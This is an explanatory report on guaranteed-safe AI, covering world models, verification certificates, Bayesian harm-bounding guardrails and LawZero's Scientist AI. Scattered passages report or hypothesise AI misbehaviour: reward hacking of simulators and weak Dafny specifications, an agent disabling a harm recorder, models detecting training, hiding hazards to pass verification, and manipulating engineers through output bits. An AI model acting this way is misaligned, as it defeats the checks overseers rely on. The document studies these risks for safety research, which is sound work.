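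Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem is general. With three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can at the same time accept every possible set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options only by how people rank those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. According to Reddy's *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, Mishra concluded from such results that developers should concentrate on specialised systems with narrower goals. But Korinek and Balwit write that Arrow's theorem is no reason to give up entirely on aligning AI with society as a whole.

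The theorem concerns rankings, which leaves room for bargaining rules, since they also use the strength of people's preferences. But people can misstate how strongly they feel. If the residents below the dam claimed that their gain was 1 − x instead of 1 − x², Nash's rule would lower the ceiling from 45.8 to 45.0 metres, and their true gain would rise from 0.67 to 0.75. Dong and colleagues assume that people report truthfully and leave the incentive to lie for later work.

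When stakeholders have to choose a single number, the median of their preferences is harder to manipulate than the average. If five people want ceilings of 42, 44, 45, 47 and 49 metres, the median is 45, and the person who wants 49 can't change it by demanding 60, though that would raise the average from 45.4 to 47.6. This works if people like a ceiling less the further it is from their favourite, and such preferences also prevent voting cycles. However, the median gives the same weight to someone whose house might flood as to someone who sails on the reservoir at weekends.

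People's moral preferences can also change, and ARIA's call cites research on this instability among the problems with existing elicitation methods. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), co-written by Edelman and Lowe, who lead the team on formal models of society, proposes "thick models of value" for aligning AI systems and institutions together. A simpler precaution is to let approvals expire. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying some systems for a fixed period, after which they shut down or switch to a safe mode unless they pass verification again. Stakeholders could also renegotiate the specification at each renewal.

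### People without a seat, and experts with the pen

Every rule so far takes the list of participants as given. If a village across the border also lies below the dam but is left out of the talks, all three bargaining rules ignore its losses, and the outcome still satisfies their axioms. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that formal methods can help evaluate efforts to include marginalised groups but cannot replace those efforts. They suggest that civil society organisations or regulators with technical expertise could represent the wider public. They also want a democratic body to decide how much weight each group gets, so that developers cannot override the public with technical arguments.

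Dalrymple and colleagues argue that guaranteed-safe AI makes democratic oversight easier, because regulators and other outsiders can read the specification and object to it. Developers in other safety-critical industries already have to state the assumptions behind their risk figures. A readable specification is an advantage over training a network on thousands of ratings, which gives the public no specific rule to dispute.

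Still, few members of the public can read temporal logic. A public meeting might agree that the dam must never flood anyone's home, but a specialist would then have to define "flood" and decide whether a caravan is a home. The verifier would enforce the specialist's formula rather than the sentence the meeting approved. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report who defines a safety constraint and whether it suppresses some populations more than others. For the dam, that report would have to include the specialist's definitions.

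### Rivals and nuclear treaties

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that proofs could also help rivals who have very little trust in each other, because each side could check a certificate showing that the other's system meets an agreed specification. They compare this to nuclear treaties, and say countries could ratify several of these largely because each could verify that the others were not turning nuclear activities to military purposes. They don't name a treaty, but the description fits the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which international inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them.

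A certificate is in some ways better than an inspection, because a foreign government could check it at home, and cryptography might let it do so without learning how the system works. But inspectors measure uranium directly, whereas a proof is about a mathematical description of a program. Ammann points out that the recipient needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in question. That requires trustworthy hardware or visits to the data centre, so certificates would not remove the need for inspectors.

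Iraq's record shows a larger gap in the analogy. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly checked the country's declared nuclear material while it ran a secret weapons programme. Similarly, a proof about a declared AI system provides no information about an undeclared one. Enriching uranium at least requires scarce material and specialised equipment, but a finished AI model is a file that people can copy. The nearest equivalent to uranium is computing power, which the signed receipts proposed for AI chips are meant to track.

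Verification cannot keep a country in a treaty either. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. The parties also have to agree on a specification to verify against. A country that leads in AI may lose little if talks fail, so it can hold out for looser limits, like the farmers with wells. By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

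## 2024 and 2025: the dispute over what the guarantee promises

Much of the argument over guaranteed-safe AI in 2024 and 2025 was about the gap between world models and the real world. A government that checks a rival's certificate learns that a policy meets a specification in a world model, but not how often the real world departs from that model.

### A conditional promise

The guarantee has an "if" in it. If the world model covers everything the real system might do that matters to the specification, then the chance of a violation is at most δ, the figure the verifier has proved. If the model leaves out something that matters, the proof sets no limit on the risk. The overall risk therefore has two parts:

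P(violation) ≤ δ + P(the world departs from the model).

Engineers can estimate the second part with the (1 − ε)ⁿ formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, where ε is the largest chance that the model is wrong in any one step. For the pump with a backup, the verifier proved a δ of about 0.002 over 100 steps, and the operators' limit was 0.005. Suppose the engineers believe that the model is wrong in at most one step in 10,000. Model error then adds

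1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01,

and the total comes to about 0.012, more than twice the limit. This is a cautious figure, because it counts every departure from the model as a failure and many departures are harmless.

By this calculation, the engineers would need an ε of at most about 0.00003 to stay within the limit. By the 3/n rule, supporting that figure with 95% confidence takes 100,000 steps without a departure, or 1,000 full runs. Testing the station directly against the limit of 0.005 would take only 600 clean runs. If trials are the only evidence for the model, the proof therefore requires more testing than the direct approach for a single policy. The model reduces testing when engineers can reuse it for many policies, or when they have other evidence for it, such as well-established physics or a manufacturer's records of thousands of similar pumps.

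### When a search finds the model's errors

The error rate also depends on the policy. Suppose the pump vibrates badly at two of its 200 speeds and the world model leaves this out. The operators have rarely used those speeds, so the model is wrong in only one in 10,000 of their recorded steps. In the model, those two speeds use the least electricity. A search for the policy that uses the least electricity and passes verification will therefore produce one that always runs the pump at one of those speeds. The model is then wrong in every step, so ε is 1 and the formula gives no guarantee, although the proof is still valid.

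An AI system can exploit errors in a model without being hostile. A program trained to land a simulated aircraft on a carrier learned to crash into the deck at very high speed, because a numerical overflow in the simulator made the crash count as a good landing. A hostile system could look for such errors on purpose. Omohundro gave an example of adversarial interference in the comments on *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, a post he wrote with Goldhaber in August 2024. Mechanical engineers have good models of how steel beams bend, but an adversary who can interfere with their manufacture can make those models false. Omohundro concluded that formal models also have to cover weaknesses in their own assumptions.

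Using a set of models solves part of the problem. If the proof has to hold for the highest pump fault rate in the set, an optimistic guess about that rate cannot improve the search's result. But the set does not help with vibration if every model in it omits vibration. The engineers could forbid all speeds they have not measured, and give up whatever savings those speeds offer. They could also measure ε while the optimised policy runs, but that means testing the policy, with the usual limits of testing.

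### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

The most detailed criticism was Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), which compares the proposals with what formal verification does for engineers today. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could show that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but not that the landing would succeed, or even that the computer would not short-circuit. According to an analysis Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

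Dickson expects near-term guarantees to cover, at best, rough approximations of a system's physical behaviour over short periods. Self-driving cars support this view, since none comes with a proof that it will not crash, even though companies have spent millions of dollars on their safety.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, made a related point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks the three-part design only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers list the threats that worry them and work out directly why each would or would not be a problem. He had turned down an offer to co-write the 2024 paper.

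Ammann answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, arguing mainly that a model can be sound without being exact, for example by predicting only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. Hatfield-Dodds found it "risible" to claim that such models could also rule out enough to be useful. Neither side could point to a demonstration on a large physical system. Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda "vaporware", and a commenter objected that the paper defining it was less than a year old.

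Dalrymple and colleagues gave a different answer to the worry that the world is too chaotic to model. They argue that the most alarming scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans, and that a world predictable enough for that is predictable enough for an adequate world model. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a verifier has to bound the results of every plan the system might choose, while an attacker only has to predict how one successful plan will unfold. The attacker's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network that nobody can interpret.

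Ammann also makes a concession in the reply, writing that the approach suits fields that are well understood scientifically and not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains. A water plant would fit this description better than a Mars landing or a city street.

### Unknown biology

The disagreement was sharpest over DNA. One example in the 2024 paper is an AI system that would verify, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a cautious limit. Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus affects people is to simulate an entire human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation do not exist either. When scientists at Google mapped one-millionth of a human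 brain, the map took up 1,400 terabytes. A whole brain in the same detail would need about 1.4 billion terabytes.

A commenter called this a straw man, because the 2024 paper also includes the narrower goal of building a machine that cannot make certain pathogens. Dickson's argument does not apply to that goal, but it is a serious objection to a system that must judge any sequence it is given.

Omohundro defended a version of the list in which a biosafety board would approve safe sequences and the machine would make nothing else. The proof would then need no biology, but nobody could make anything new until the board had reviewed it. Hatfield-Dodds had already set the exercise of writing a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking the work of the biologist Kevin Esvelt.

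Ammann took on the harder goal. Analysts could show that a virus cannot infect people without predicting details such as how often a patient will cough. They could pair each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the two could let the virus in. Each calculation would cover a patch of cell membrane only 100 nanometres in radius. If a virus had 20 proteins and human cells had 5,000 relevant surface proteins, the check would take 100,000 small calculations instead of one enormous simulation. It would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

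This answers the objection about starting data, since a bound on what can happen in a small patch of membrane does not depend on a map of the whole body. But each calculation would have to produce a bound that is both certain and informative, and nobody has shown that this is possible. Checking pairs could miss proteins that act only in combination. The method also covers only viral entry, and Dickson had mentioned another route, in which someone inserts a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA. Ammann acknowledges that the full scheme is too hard for current technology.

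### Unpredictable people

Whether a chatbot's answer misinforms anyone depends on who reads it. Dickson points out that the user might post the answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so a modeller would not even know whose mind to model. A genuine photograph can also mislead people if someone presents it out of context.

Ammann agrees about chatbots and does not propose to verify them. The reply also excludes problems that depend on what particular individuals do, unless their differences average out. For example, a grid operator can predict a city's electricity demand quite well without knowing when any one household will boil a kettle.

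A very capable AI system might still try to manipulate the engineers who read its output. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. Suppose the specification requires the cheapest safe pumping schedule and includes a fixed rule for breaking ties. Only one schedule is then correct, and the AI system can either supply it or refuse. Its choice conveys at most one bit, compared with about 10 bits when it can pick any of 1,000 schedules.

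A reader of the reply turned this into a rule about psychology, under which designers would assume that a message below a certain number of bits cannot manipulate anyone and would limit the number of requests accordingly. The reader noted that nobody knows what the bit threshold should be, and that a system's response time could carry extra bits.

A proof of uniqueness has the considerable advantage of not requiring a model of the human mind, but few jobs have a single correct answer. Another commenter, who had done part of a PhD on generating programs automatically, asked what share of economically valuable work would qualify, and got no figure. Where uniqueness cannot be proved, Ammann would accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry. If the system could choose among only four schedules a day, a month of schedules would convey 60 bits instead of 300.

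### From a lock to general intelligence

Goldhaber and Omohundro's post proposed a list of projects, including a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. Hatfield-Dodds called it "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that nobody would manage it. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. At those stakes, Goldhaber breaks even on average with about a 9% chance of winning.

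Under the terms they agreed in the comments, Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless someone has produced a formally verified lock design that rules out mechanical picking and allows at least 1,000 different keys, along with at least three locks consistent with that design. If so, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one of the locks, and they get to see the design in advance. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail. If nobody makes a credible attempt, each side gives half its stake to charity.

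Goldhaber later put the chance of success below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months, but did not concede. By July 2026, no one had posted a settlement in the thread.

If no lock appears, the field will have moved more slowly than its supporters hoped. That would be weak evidence that such a lock is impossible, since Goldhaber's doubts came from a lack of projects, not a failed attempt. The discussion showed that even a lock is hard to specify. One reader asked whether a key-shaped device with pressure sensors and adjustable cuts would count as a pick. Omohundro wanted the design to withstand such a device too, by physically separating the part that reads the key from the part that checks it.

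A lock has one job and few moving parts, so success with one would be little evidence that the approach works for an artificial general intelligence. Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk that verification tools cannot usefully handle even a small language model with a few billion parameters. Ammann and Omohundro largely accept this, but answer that they want proofs about what a gate lets through, regardless of the network behind it. Omohundro thinks an AI system should not act in a dangerous setting unless it can prove its action safe. A commenter thought that applying this rule to every potentially dangerous use would be "cripplingly uncompetitive" even after a massive effort to improve verification.

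Supporters also disagree about how capable an AI system the method could contain. Ammann aims to contain systems that are dangerous in the wrong hands or could copy themselves out of a laboratory, but cannot discover and exploit new physics by computation alone. Omohundro wants the most critical infrastructure to be secure against any agent that obeys the laws of physics. A proof of that security would hold only if people understood those laws correctly in every respect the agent could exploit.

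Dickson doubted that AI would help with the modelling in time. An artificial general intelligence is by definition about as good as a human expert, and human experts have already spent millions of hours on physics and biology without producing the necessary models. Dickson concluded that decisive help would come only from a superintelligence, and by then it would be too late. Ammann expected much earlier help from AI assistants that draft parts of a model and generate counterexamples for people to examine.

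In a November 2025 talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that the success rate for automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. AI systems asked to write verified code succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Dickson had expected AI to get better at proofs. These results bear on only part of the dispute because they do not measure whether AI can write an accurate model of a river or a cell.

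### The word "guarantee"

Dickson wrote that most advocates believe they can guarantee failure rates of 0% for complex AI systems in the physical world. Martinez Suñe replied in the comments that this was unfair, because the 2024 paper lets a specification allow some probability of harm. The pump's limit of 0.005 is an example. The reply corrects Dickson about the 0% figure, but the verifier's 0.002 is still a probability within the model. Anyone who quotes it as the station's actual risk is making the mistake Dickson warns about.

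Hatfield-Dodds thought monitoring a system during operation was an excellent idea, but would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a ...". That is true of an unconditional guarantee, but if the guarantee depends on a condition, monitoring can detect when that condition stops holding.

Some people who work on the approach also dislike the name. One commented that "guaranteed safe" is a misnomer because the approach supplies a few layers of "swiss cheese", safety engineers' image for a stack of barriers that each have holes. Another commenter had not understood the proposal that way.

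Hatfield-Dodds's more damaging complaint was that supporters discuss closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but the need for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when arguing that it is important. He added that the two claims often come from different people. Ammann makes both claims in reply, and connects them by arguing that many narrow applications would add up, especially if they secured power grids, water supplies and software against attack. This is a reasonable case for building them, but they would offer no protection where a powerful AI system acts outside those domains with no gate in its way.

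### Making assumptions explicit

Supporters' most general reply is that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Dalrymple and colleagues add that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably no method can ensure it.

The first half of this is right and useful in practice. Once the engineers have written down that the backup fails in at most 1% of faults, they can test the figure, monitor it and make somebody responsible for it. A clean test record also depends on assumptions, but these are easier to overlook.

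The second half goes too far. Doctors had good evidence that aspirin was reasonably safe long before anyone knew how it worked. A trial takes place in the real world, so it includes factors that nobody has thought of. If the engineers ran the pump at one of its two bad speeds, it would vibrate whether or not their model included vibration. A proof covers every speed, but only for the factors in the model. Writing down assumptions doesn't protect against the ones nobody noticed, and a search for the cheapest policy may find one that violates them.

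### Assessments from 2025 and 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to be catastrophic, do not ask for a proof of safety. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because people might be wrong about how the real world works. Dalrymple and colleagues would accept that reason, and their guarantee allows for such errors. But for a system much more capable than its designers, errors in the world model could account for nearly all of the risk, and a small δ would then provide little assurance of safety.

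Researchers who use formal methods have also become more specific about where these methods help. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, posted in October 2025, states that a proof connects a program to its specification but not the specification to the world. It favours strengthening widely used software such as SSH, which people use to log in to remote computers. Late that year, the field's newsletter, *Can we secure AI with formal methods?*, dropped a web address based on the initials of "guaranteed safe AI" and focused more directly on AI security.

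*Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on a Stanford University website, is more optimistic. It argues that AI agents have made formal methods practical, so people can concentrate on whether a proof answers the right question. Its example is Amazon's use of Lean to verify Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. This works best for software like Cedar, whose behaviour depends mainly on its code and inputs. At the pumping station, the engineers would also have to find out about the vibration.

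## 2024 to 2026: learned world models and bounds on harm

Engineers can model a pumping station by hand because it has few parts and rarely changes. A warehouse where robots deliver packages is harder to model because people keep moving shelves, blocking corridors and changing their routines. A robot could instead learn a model from its own experience, but a learned model can be wrong with high confidence. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a robot that trains in the main corridor and then considers a shortcut it has rarely visited. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the forklifts that drive through it never appeared in the training data. A verifier that relied on this model could prove that the robot will not collide with anything there.

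Some researchers try to make learned models easier to check by having language models write them as programs. Others design systems that keep many theories of the world and block an action if a plausible theory predicts too much harm.

### World models as programs

For the water tank from earlier, writing such a program might go as follows:

1. A language model reads the plant's manual and writes a function that adds each minute's inflow to the level and subtracts 2 metres if the drain is open.
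2. A test program runs the function on the plant's records. In one record the tank held 0.5 metres, the drain was open and nothing flowed in. The function predicts −1.5 metres, but the gauge showed 0.
3. The language model sees the failed case and adds a rule that the level cannot fall below zero.
4. The cycle repeats until the function reproduces every record.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes two early systems of this kind, both from 2024. WorldCoder wrote Python functions for an environment's behaviour and rewards, and repaired them when they did not match observed events. It also favoured optimistic programs, in which the agent could reach a reward. This bias encourages exploration but is wrong for a safety model. GIF-MCTS searched through many edited versions of a program for the one that best fit the recorded events.

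Newer systems handle more kinds of tasks. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), Lehrach and colleagues (2025) turn the written rules of a game into a Python simulator, which a planner uses to look ahead for good moves. TheoryCoder (2025) adds a layer of high-level planning above the Python functions. AutoWebWorld (2026) models websites as a finite set of states with transitions that a program can check.

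*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes a method that accepts a program as a world model only if it has the required form and runs in a sandbox without breaking the world's declared invariants. A second language model may also criticise the program. In a test of how far ahead simulations stayed accurate, the program predicted the state exactly at every depth, while the alternative's accuracy varied. The test had only three runs, so it provides little evidence of how quickly the alternative becomes inaccurate. The program's perfect score also measures only agreement with the world's declared rules, so a program could follow a water plant's manual exactly and still be wrong about a drain that has silted up.

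Testing on real records reduces this problem but does not remove it. Suppose the tank has never stood above 9 metres. In one program, the drain lowers the water by 2 metres a minute at any level. In another, it does the same up to 9 metres, but floating debris blocks it above that. Both programs reproduce every record and disagree only above 9 metres, where the answer matters a great deal. People can at least read the two programs and notice the disagreement, which they could not do with two neural networks.

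The programs can also include probabilities. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) uses language models to write a probabilistic model for the situation at hand, so nobody has to describe the whole world in advance. But if several models fit the evidence, someone still has to decide how much weight to give each.

### A committee of theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare judging whether an action is dangerous to consulting a committee of wise people. The members' theories all fit the data, and one unknown member is right. If the committee votes, that member may be outvoted. Following whoever predicts the most harm is safe, but a single eccentric member could then veto everything. As a compromise, the paper proposes listening to the most worried members whose theories are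 still plausible.

The system starts with a list of theories, which may be infinite, and a prior weight for each. After it observes data D, Bayes' rule gives each theory τ a posterior weight:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ).

A theory gains weight if it made the data likely. Each theory also gives a probability h(τ) that a proposed action will cause harm. For each action, the guardrail has to compute a new bound on h(τ*), where τ* is the unknown true theory.

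Suppose first that the observations are independent draws from the same distribution. If the true theory τ* is on the list and no two theories are equivalent, its weight P(τ* | D) tends to 1 as data accumulate. The guardrail picks the theory τ̃ with the largest product of weight and harm probability, P(τ | D) × h(τ). Once τ* has the largest weight, h(τ̃) is at least h(τ*), because a theory with a smaller weight can only match the product for τ* if its harm probability is at least as high.

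This proof doesn't say how much data is enough. Until the true theory leads, the rule can pick a theory that is too optimistic.

A robot's observations are rarely independent, because its own choices determine what it sees. In that case the true theory may never dominate. Bengio and colleagues use a weaker fact: with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. It follows that

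h(τ*) ≤ max [P(τ | D) × h(τ)] / (δ × P(τ*)),

where P(τ*) is the true theory's prior weight. This bound is often useless, since dividing by two small numbers can give a result above 1.

For a second, tighter bound, the guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ × P(τ*), the true theory stays in this set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest harm probability given by any theory in the set is then an upper bound on the true harm probability.

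### Three theories about a shortcut

Suppose the delivery robot is considering the shortcut, and its operators allow at most a 0.5% chance of a collision per trip. It began by treating three theories as equally likely, and its observations have since produced these weights:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance of collision | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forklifts use the shortcut | 0.70 | 0.01% | 0.00007 |
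| Forklifts pass occasionally | 0.25 | 0.2% | 0.0005 |
| Forklifts often come round a blind corner | 0.05 | 3% | 0.0015 |

The plausibility-weighted average chance of a collision is about 0.21%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the trip. The rule for independent data uses the blind-corner theory, which has the largest product, and blocks the trip because 3% is above the limit.

For data that are not independent, 90% confidence means that δ is 0.1, so α has to be below 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.033. The blind-corner theory has 5% of the total weight, so it stays in the set and the guardrail blocks the trip again. (The looser formula gives a bound of 4.5%.)

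Suppose the robot now checks the entrance to the shortcut 40 times from a safe distance and sees no forklift. If the three theories put the chance of seeing one on each check at 0, 1% and 10%, their weights become about 0.806, 0.193 and 0.0009. Both rules then exclude the blind-corner theory. The most worrying theory left gives a 0.2% chance of a collision, so the guardrail allows the trip.

### The exploding bandit

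Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Each of the ten options had a random subset of ten possible features, and its average payoff was the number of valuable features it had. The agent knew each option's features but not which features were valuable, which left 2¹⁰ = 1,024 theories about which ones were. If a payoff exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so the most rewarding options were also the most dangerous. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps, and each setting ran for 10,000 episodes.

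One guardrail was given the true theory, which a real guardrail would not have. With it, the agent almost never exploded when the limit on risk per step was low enough, but often did when the limit was 10%. A loose limit is unsafe over many steps even with perfect knowledge, because an agent that took a 10% risk 25 times would explode with probability 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

The guardrail that averaged over theories also had no explosions at low limits, though the agent generally earned less reward than with the cheating guardrail. The set-based guardrail's results depended heavily on α. It rarely rejected anything when α was near 1, and explosions were frequent, but as α approached 0 it rejected almost every action, so the agent was safe and earned little. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the simple average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The rule for independent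 data, whose assumptions did not hold here, was about as cautious as the set-based guardrail with a low α.

In this experiment, each theory started with a weight of 1/1,024, so a guarantee with 90% confidence requires α to be below about 0.0001, near the values at which the agent can do hardly anything. At high values of α, the bound still held more often than guaranteed, but mostly for fairly safe actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk.

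### Where the bounds can fail

All of these bounds assume that the true theory is on the list. If oil on the floor of the shortcut makes robots skid, and none of the three theories mentions oil, the robot's checks for forklifts will only make it more confident. When the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the weight settles on the theories that best fit the observations, but these may still predict harm poorly. Bengio and colleagues hope for bounds that need only partial theories, such as the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong.

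A real system would have far too many theories for exact calculation, so a neural network would have to estimate their weights. Suppose it gives the blind-corner theory 0.5% instead of 5% and adds the difference to the first theory. Both rules would then allow the trip they should block. This error of 4.5 percentage points might look minor in a test of average accuracy. An agent that proposes many actions could also learn which actions' risks the network underestimates, much as a search for a cheap pumping policy finds the errors in a world model.

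Longer lists of theories make excessive caution more likely. A fourth theory might be that forklifts enter the shortcut only when a robot does. Watching from outside could never reduce this theory's weight relative to the theory that the shortcut is empty, and the guardrail would never let the robot go in to test it. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. An employee could drive the robot through the shortcut a few times, but someone would have to give a similar demonstration for every useful action that the guardrail blocks because of an untested theory.

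The records of harm may be unreliable. The theories "harm occurred" and "the system recorded harm" fit the data equally well as long as the recording works. If an agent disables the recorder, later data will favour the second theory, which does not count unrecorded harm. A cautious guardrail can keep both theories in its set and block the first attempt at tampering, provided that the true theory counts tampering as harm.

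### Scientist AI

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would estimate probabilities without having goals of its own. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that Bengio had founded LawZero, a non-profit with about $30m in funding, to build it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. The central component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true, given everything in its training data. It would learn from text that another process has sorted into facts and claims. Measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. If someone writes on a website that the Earth is flat, the data record only that the claim was made there, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether it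 is true. The aim is for the Predictor to explain human writing without imitating the goals and deceptions in it.

The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never rewards the Predictor for what its answers cause. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts his team will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. The Predictor may forecast the effects of its answers, but its training score depends only on a fixed set of data.

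Separate guardrail code decides which answers to release. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, then a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to serious harm. The guardrail compares the risk of releasing the answer with the risk of withholding it, and withholds it.

This guardrail uses the Predictor's overall probability of harm, which averages over theories, so it is closer to the simple average in the bandit experiment than to the rules that rely on the most worrying theory. With the same 0.5% limit, it would have let the robot enter the shortcut at the start. Designers can set a lower threshold to allow for errors, but the result would not be the bound from 2024.

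Limiting the risk from each answer does not limit the total risk either. The guardrail measures risk in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.05 and the effects add up, the risk rises from 1% to 60%. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues therefore assume separately that the guardrail keeps the total risk acceptable when the Predictor's estimates are ideal.

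Their main theorem concerns whether training could produce a dangerous Predictor by accident:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

To define R, they group all possible Predictors by training score. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training begins, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such coordination.

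The proof takes only a few lines once C is assumed to exist, so the strength of the result depends almost entirely on the sizes of C and R. The paper gives reasons for these sizes but no measurements. R would be especially hard to measure because hardly any untrained networks predict well, so researchers could not sample enough good Predictors to count the dangerous ones. The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that other people build on top of the Predictor.

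Much of the system is still a plan. The 2026 paper lists requirements for sorting facts from claims but gives no algorithm for doing it. The experiments on LawZero's research page concern existing language models. One study found that models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers disturbed their internal activations, often with perfect accuracy. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained. This is a reason to worry about current models, but it is not evidence that the Predictor would work.

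LawZero's first goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. In July 2026, LawZero announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components at scale (LawZero, 2026). It plans to show its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* Bengio told reporters at the launch that the guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. Building such a guardrail would be expensive because the design does not start from a pre-trained language model. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding partly independent controls, which would help when the Predictor misjudges a danger that another check can detect.

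### Foundation world models

Delgrange wants to combine learned models with formal verification while an agent is working. A "foundation world model" would be a lasting, general model that agents could reuse for new tasks, and it would include a measure of how reliable each part is. Bengio's oracle blocks the shortcut if a plausible theory predicts a collision. Delgrange's verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified because the robot has too little experience there, even if nobody has thought of forklifts or oil. This is an advantage when the true theory is missing, but it depends on detecting that a situation is new. A robot that has used the shortcut hundreds of times at night may wrongly treat it as familiar during the day.

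In Delgrange's proposal, when a robot meets something new, a language model would write a small program describing it, and a verifier would check the program and return counterexamples. The language model would then revise the program, and the robot would try a limited task and collect more data. Delgrange also suggests accepting a new policy only if it is at least as good as the old one in every model that fits the data. This rule is similar to the oracle's cautious set, but it compares the new policy with the old one instead of with a fixed limit on harm.

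The proposal is a research agenda without experiments. Delgrange acknowledges that the programs may be inconsistent, that repeated verification may be too slow, and that errors may grow as the world model and the specification drift. The last problem is serious for guaranteed-safe AI because the language model would revise both. If a corridor is blocked, the language model might reasonably change the route, but it might also relax the rule about keeping clear of workers. Delgrange would also reward the language model when its programs pass verification. The model that learned to exploit weak Dafny specifications was trained with a similar reward. A language model trained this way could learn to leave hazards such as forklifts out of its programs so that they pass more easily.

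## Formal languages for models, specifications and certificates

Delgrange's robot would describe each new situation as a small program, but programs are only one of the notations that engineers use to model the world. A water plant needs at least four:

- Differential equations describe how fast the water level rises and how quickly chlorine decays.
- A Markov process gives the probability of each next state, given the current one. It suits a pump that fails at random.
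- A Petri net shows tokens moving between places. A delivery of chlorine moves a token from "lorry" to "store", and dosing cannot start while the store has no token.
- A computer program sets the valves.

An accident can involve all four. A late lorry leaves the store empty, the program switches to a reserve supply whose pump then fails, and the chlorine in the pipes decays below 1 milligram per litre. Specialists have good tools for each notation, but a guarantee about the outlet has to cover the whole chain. The engineers could translate everything into one Markov process. With 1,000 water levels, 1,000 chlorine concentrations, 20 stock levels and two pump states, it would have 40 million states. They would also have to prove that rounding the levels had left out no behaviour.

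### One foundation for many notations

In its 2024 call for theory proposals, ARIA asked for languages that could express all of these models, along with causal models, games and neural networks. Modellers should be able to join models of different kinds, switch between them (from a dry-weather model to a flood model, for instance) and prove that one is a sound abstraction of another. A small change to one component should require only small changes to the proofs. Ammann calls the common foundation a "meta-ontology". In its most ambitious form, this foundation would do for uncertain knowledge what Codd's 1970 relational model, which led to the query language SQL, did for databases.

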